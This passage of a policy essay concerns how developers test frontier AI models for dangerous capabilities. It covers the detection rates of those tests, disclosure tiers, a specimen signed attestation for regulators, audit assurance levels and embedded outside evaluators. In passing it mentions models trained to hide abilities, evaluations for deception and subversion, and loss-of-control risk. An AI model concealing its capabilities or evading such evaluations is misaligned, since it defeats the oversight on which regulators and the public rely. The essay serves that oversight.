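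Knowing a test's detection rate would make a null result much easier to interpret. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that its model has or lacks a dangerous ability. If its test finds the ability in 90% of models that have it, and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't, a null result lowers the chance that the ability is present from 50% to 10%. If the test finds the ability in only half of the models that have it, the chance falls only to 36%. Kaur notes that developers routinely build models suitable for measuring this rate but almost never report it.

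The known positive also has to resemble the ability that worries the developer. Testers who can find a hidden talent for mathematics might still miss an ability to design a pathogen, just as surveillance that found paralysed children in Borno's towns could miss those in its inaccessible villages. A developer may be reluctant to create a dangerous model just to check a test, but it can sometimes use a stronger existing model. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was below Critical. It could run the same tests on Astra, which it now considers Critical. If Astra also came out below Critical, the July finding would lose most of its value.

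### Secrecy and narrower claims

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything about their tests. Detailed biological questions and answers could help an attacker, and a published test may end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without having the ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that methods for drawing out dangerous abilities can also be sensitive. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, recommends publishing one example question with hazardous details removed, and full methods when the test is already public.

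Null findings also help developers decide which safeguards a model needs. A company that treated every model as Critical until proven otherwise would spend money on safeguards that many models did not need, and might delay useful products. A null finding from good tests can justify lighter safeguards even though some doubt remains. Kaur's calculations support this for harms that would show up often in testing.

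Critics reply that much of the missing information is not dangerous. The number of attempts, how many concerned the same task, and how often the test found a known ability would give an attacker little help. For more sensitive material, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose three levels of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference:

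| What researchers disclose | What the paper may claim |
|---|---|
| Enough for anyone to rerun the test | Full support for its conclusion |
| Sensitive material to confidential reviewers, with a public summary | Strong but qualified support |
| Nothing that outsiders can review, with a public explanation | Background information only |

A company that refused even confidential review could still describe its experience, but could not use it as proof that a model was below a threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" the claim. The company might have to replace "the model cannot help make a biological weapon" with "our staff did not find this ability in tests that nobody else has reviewed".

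Vishwarupe and colleagues use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, to show why they want such a rule. They chose this example because they considered it the most cooperative disclosure then available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside organisations published evaluations. Yet important parts of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the findings that mattered for safety.

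Few people are qualified to do confidential review, and some of them have worked with the companies they would assess. The proposal would exclude reviewers who had collaborated with a company in the previous five years, which could leave very few. Its trial would cover at most five papers per conference, and developers could avoid review by publishing a system card on their own websites. As a partial alternative, SecureBio publishes its own reports when the results are suitable for release, and corrects them if it finds an error or changes its mind.

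Some claims could not be established even with full disclosure. Kaur calculates that if a model gives a harmful answer less than about once in 72,000 responses, getting no harmful answers from 100,000 independent prompts would less than double the odds in favour of a rate half as high. Kaur recommends that a developer facing such a risk state that clean results cannot settle the question and name the other evidence it relies on.

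## How an attestation about dangerous capability tests could be written and checked

No AI law yet requires a company officer to sign an attestation about the results of dangerous capability tests, but developers have answered similar questions for outside evaluators. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

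The sample attestation below would turn such a checklist into a signed filing to a regulator. The sample and the suggested rules for using it are original proposals, except for rules credited to someone else.

### A specimen

An attestation on dangerous capability tests could cover every model above the legal size limit that the company trained or used between two stated dates, including models that only its own staff used. For each model and each capability on the regulator's list, the company would answer "found", "not found after the tests in the schedule", or "not tested, or not tested well enough to tell". The schedule would list every test the company ran, including abandoned runs, and every test on the regulator's list that it did not run, with the reason. For each test, it would give the model version, the safeguards switched off, the tools supplied, the number of tasks and attempts,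 and the staff hours spent. For each "not found" answer, it would also give the lowest success rate that the tests had a 95% chance of detecting, the number of models known to have the capability that went through the same tests, and how many of them the tests identified. The company would attach every unresolved doubt about an answer that its staff or outside evaluators had put in writing. The chief executive and the head of testing would sign the whole statement, the staff who ran each test would sign for their part, and the company would tell the regulator if anyone refused.

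Clause 1 covers internal models so that the regulator does not have to wait for a release. The list of models also lets the regulator spot a missing answer, though not a model the company left off. A company that relies on tests of a stronger model would give answer (c) for the weaker one and explain the comparison. This would keep one mistaken finding from producing several more.

Answer (c) is deliberately broad, because a result close to a threshold is easy to report as clean. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in a private version was just below two, and that the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated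 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Under the specimen, a company with a result that uncertain could not answer "not found".

Answer (c) would also cover tests with no clear result. For example, METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol through a set of software tasks in June, but the measurement depended heavily on how METR analysed the runs.

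Clause 3 includes abandoned runs because a company could otherwise repeat a test until the model failed and report only the last attempt. A test can miss an ability because the model had too few attempts, which clause 5 would show, or because the tasks or tools were wrong, which only the known positives in clause 6 can show. The regulator would set minimums for both clauses in advance, and a company whose tests fell short would have to give answer (c).

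Clauses 7 and 8 borrow from sub-certification in company accounting. An engineer who doubts a result can put the doubt in writing or decline to sign, and the regulator would learn of either.

### One model, two statements

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Its engineers have used the model since March. The testers switch off the model's filters and give it 20 tasks, with five attempts at each. It fails all 100 attempts. The testers also run the tests on ten models that researchers have trained to have this ability and hide it, and they detect the ability in seven. Nobody tests attacks on industrial control systems, because the company has no suitable test. One engineer writes that better tools would probably have let the model succeed.

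The company could truthfully publish "our tests found no dangerous cyber capability". A regulator could check little beyond whether the statement had arrived. Without knowing the tests' detection rate, readers could not tell how much the statement should reassure them.

In the specimen, the company gives answer (b) for corporate networks, assuming its tests meet the regulator's minimums, and answer (c) for control systems. The tests detected seven of ten models known to be capable, which suggests a detection rate of 70%. If the tests never raise false alarms, a reader who saw a 50% chance that the model can break into a corporate network should lower it to 23%. Because only ten models were used, that 23% could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 39%. Under clause 5, the company reports that it could reliably detect a success rate of about 14%. It cannot claim 3%, the figure for 100 independent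 attempts, because all five attempts at a task may succeed or fail together.

The regulator now has specific facts to verify.

| Entry in the specimen | What the regulator could check | What a false entry would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have used the model since March | Records of internal use | A model kept off earlier lists |
| 100 attempts at 20 tasks, no successes | Computing logs | Successful runs the company left out |
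| Filters off, hacking tools supplied | Test settings, by rerunning a sample | Weaker testing than the company described |
| Seven of ten known positives identified | The same tests on the same ten models | An inflated detection rate |
| No test of attacks on control systems | Logs and staff interviews | An unwelcome result the company concealed |
| One engineer's written doubt | Interviews with the people who signed | Other warnings that managers suppressed |

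Suppose a criminal uses the model to break into a company's network. If the developer had published only the bare sentence, it could reply that its tests had missed the ability, and investigators would have to prove what its executives had believed. With the specimen, investigators could compare the schedule with the logs. If the logs showed 130 attempts and three successes, the developer would have to explain why it had listed only 100 failures. If the logs matched the schedule, the developer would have filed an honest false null, and other developers would learn that tests of this kind can miss the ability.

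### How deep a check has to go

Somebody has to read those logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' safety claims using non-public information. It sets out four levels of assurance, with cost estimates that it describes as very uncertain. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out evaluations or sell related services, so they would benefit from more auditing.

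| Level | Length | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's own statements, plus outside tests of the model | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Internal records and interviews; a sample of the company's tests, repeated | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
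| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, staff and decisions | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet technically feasible.

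Their sample conclusion for level 1 begins, "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence". This is better than a bare denial because it gives the length and method of the search. But level 1 would not be enough to check the specimen. Auditors at that level largely take the company's word for what it did, so they would probably not discover the 30 missing attempts. Level 2 is the lowest level at which auditors should be able to detect a company reporting only its favourable results.

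A level 2 audit would cost about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualified as a large developer in California. The shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators gained much deeper access during 2026, but developers still limited what evaluators could publish. In February and March, METR assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with companies affected its judgement, including how hard it resisted redactions. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"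 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

The terms improved in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's first assessment under this arrangement took eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and included about 15 interviews. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could tell readers about the redactions only because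 it had negotiated the right to do so.

In November, OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week project to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

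Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include a small attestation scheme. Apollo's assessors cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A refusal would therefore be informative, much like a missing warrant canary, and OpenAI could not claim the omission was accidental.

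Critics think OpenAI has delivered less than it promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers considered the programme far more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described six people working inside OpenAI for four months on training, evaluations and internal use. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that by early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a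 definitive finding.

If so, Apollo's "we found no subversion" would need the same qualifications as a developer's own denial. An outside evaluator should therefore fill in clauses 3 to 6 for its own work. A regulator would also need the unredacted version, because the restrictions on publication apply to the internal models that outsiders know least about.

### Who is fit to check

The White House accord does not define who qualifies as an outside auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The gap they describe is real, but both writers have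 a commercial interest in how it is filled. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business from a rule that required accreditation.

An auditor that relies on a developer's fees may soften its findings, but refusing payment does not remove its dependence on the developer. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have supplied the access and computing credits it uses. An evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to avoid conflict with the developer.

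ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from an AI policy group, tries to reduce both kinds of dependence. Government examiners would do all the checking at first, because ARI sees no healthy market of private verifiers yet. If one emerged, each developer would eventually choose one verifier for each type of risk, and the government would assign another. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator. The regulator would also limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer and require verifiers to rotate. A large difference between two verifiers' findings would prompt a review. This design suits null reports particularly well, because a second search is one of the few ways to find out what the first one missed.

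Brundage and colleagues add that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst about what they could not see. They also say lead auditors may need to sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing, according to research they cite.

### Making "found" the safer answer

A company that has found a dangerous ability will compare the cost of admitting it with the cost of being caught in a lie. If *D* is the cost of admitting it, *q* is the chance that a false answer comes to light and *F* is the penalty, money favours honesty only if

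qF > D

If answering "found" would delay a product and cost the company $20 million, and a false answer has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make lying unprofitable on average. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too low even if discovery were certain, though executives may also fear prison or damage to their reputations.

Besides raising *F*, regulators can lower *D*, and audits and whistleblowers raise *q*. Under ARI's plan for filings about the automation of AI research, no company would face a penalty for "a truthful disclosure alone". The plan would penalise knowingly false statements and missing records, and protect companies that corrected their own errors in good faith. Truthful disclosures about capability tests should get the same protection. Companies would still be liable for careless handling of a dangerous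 model, but regulators should guarantee that, for the same underlying failure, a company that answered "found" pays less than one that falsely answered "not found". Companies that admitted weak accounting controls had no such guarantee and seem to have fared worse than those that denied them.

If companies could answer "not tested" without consequence, they would avoid tests whose results they feared. The regulator could require the same safeguards for that answer, (c), as for answer (a), so that a company could use lighter safeguards only after a good test had found nothing. Developers already take this approach with biology when they protect a model without waiting for proof that it is dangerous. But companies would then have a strong reason to design tests that models fail, so the regulator, not the company, should set the minimums for clauses 5 and 6.

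Employees are the most likely to know about missing runs. ARI would protect whistleblowers by law and let their reports trigger an examination. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying them bounties. The specimen would also need a rule against punishing anyone who refused to sign under clause 8. The regulator should hear of a refusal directly from the employee as well as from the company.

### Dates, triggers and secrecy

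A yearly statement about AI models would often be out of date, as OpenAI's rapid move to Critical in cybersecurity showed. A new finding that can arise on any day would go unreported for an average of six months with yearly filings and about six weeks with quarterly ones.

If companies filed only when something changed, a missing filing could again mean either that nothing had changed or that the company had failed to report a change. ARI proposes that companies report on the automation of AI research every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change. Capability attestations could follow the same timetable, with a further filing before staff begin using a new model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. A signed "not found" should likewise apply only to the model version and tools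 that the company tested.

The regulator and auditor would receive the whole schedule. The public would see the three answers, the figures from clauses 5 and 6, and a description of anything withheld, none of which would help someone carry out an attack. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but it should have a fixed limit and should never apply to the regulator's copy.

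### Lawyers, executives and testing time

The most predictable criticism is that lawyers would make the statement meaningless. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" shows how much uncertainty a carefully worded sentence can leave out. The specimen limits this risk because the regulator writes the text and most of the required answers are numbers. Oaths with specific wording also did best in the tax experiment, though that evidence was only suggestive. Lawyers would still argue over what counts as an abandoned run or a new version of a model, so the regulator would have to keep updating its definitions.

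In the specimen, the chief executive attests that the company ran the listed tests and recorded the results accurately, which an executive can find out from records and from the people who signed below. The executive does not have to attest to what the model is unable to do, which nobody can know. Executives may still sign without reading, as some have with company accounts, but a false number in the schedule is easier to trace than a misleading impression.

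This objection is harder to answer when there is no agreed way to run the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. For that risk, every developer might honestly have to answer "not tested well enough to tell" for years. The regulator would learn that nobody could rule the danger out, but could not use the attestations to decide which developer was safer.

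There is less evidence on whether requiring signatures would take time away from testing. Outside testers such as SecureBio already work to tight deadlines, and audits of accounting controls show how much paperwork can grow. Much of the schedule could come from computing logs, and the addition that would take the most work, building known positives, would improve the tests themselves. But nobody has measured how long the rest would take. A regulator could begin with cyberattacks, where testers can quickly recognise a success, and record how many hours each clause took and how often it changed an answer. It could then drop any clause that took up testers' time without changing answers or exposing false ones.
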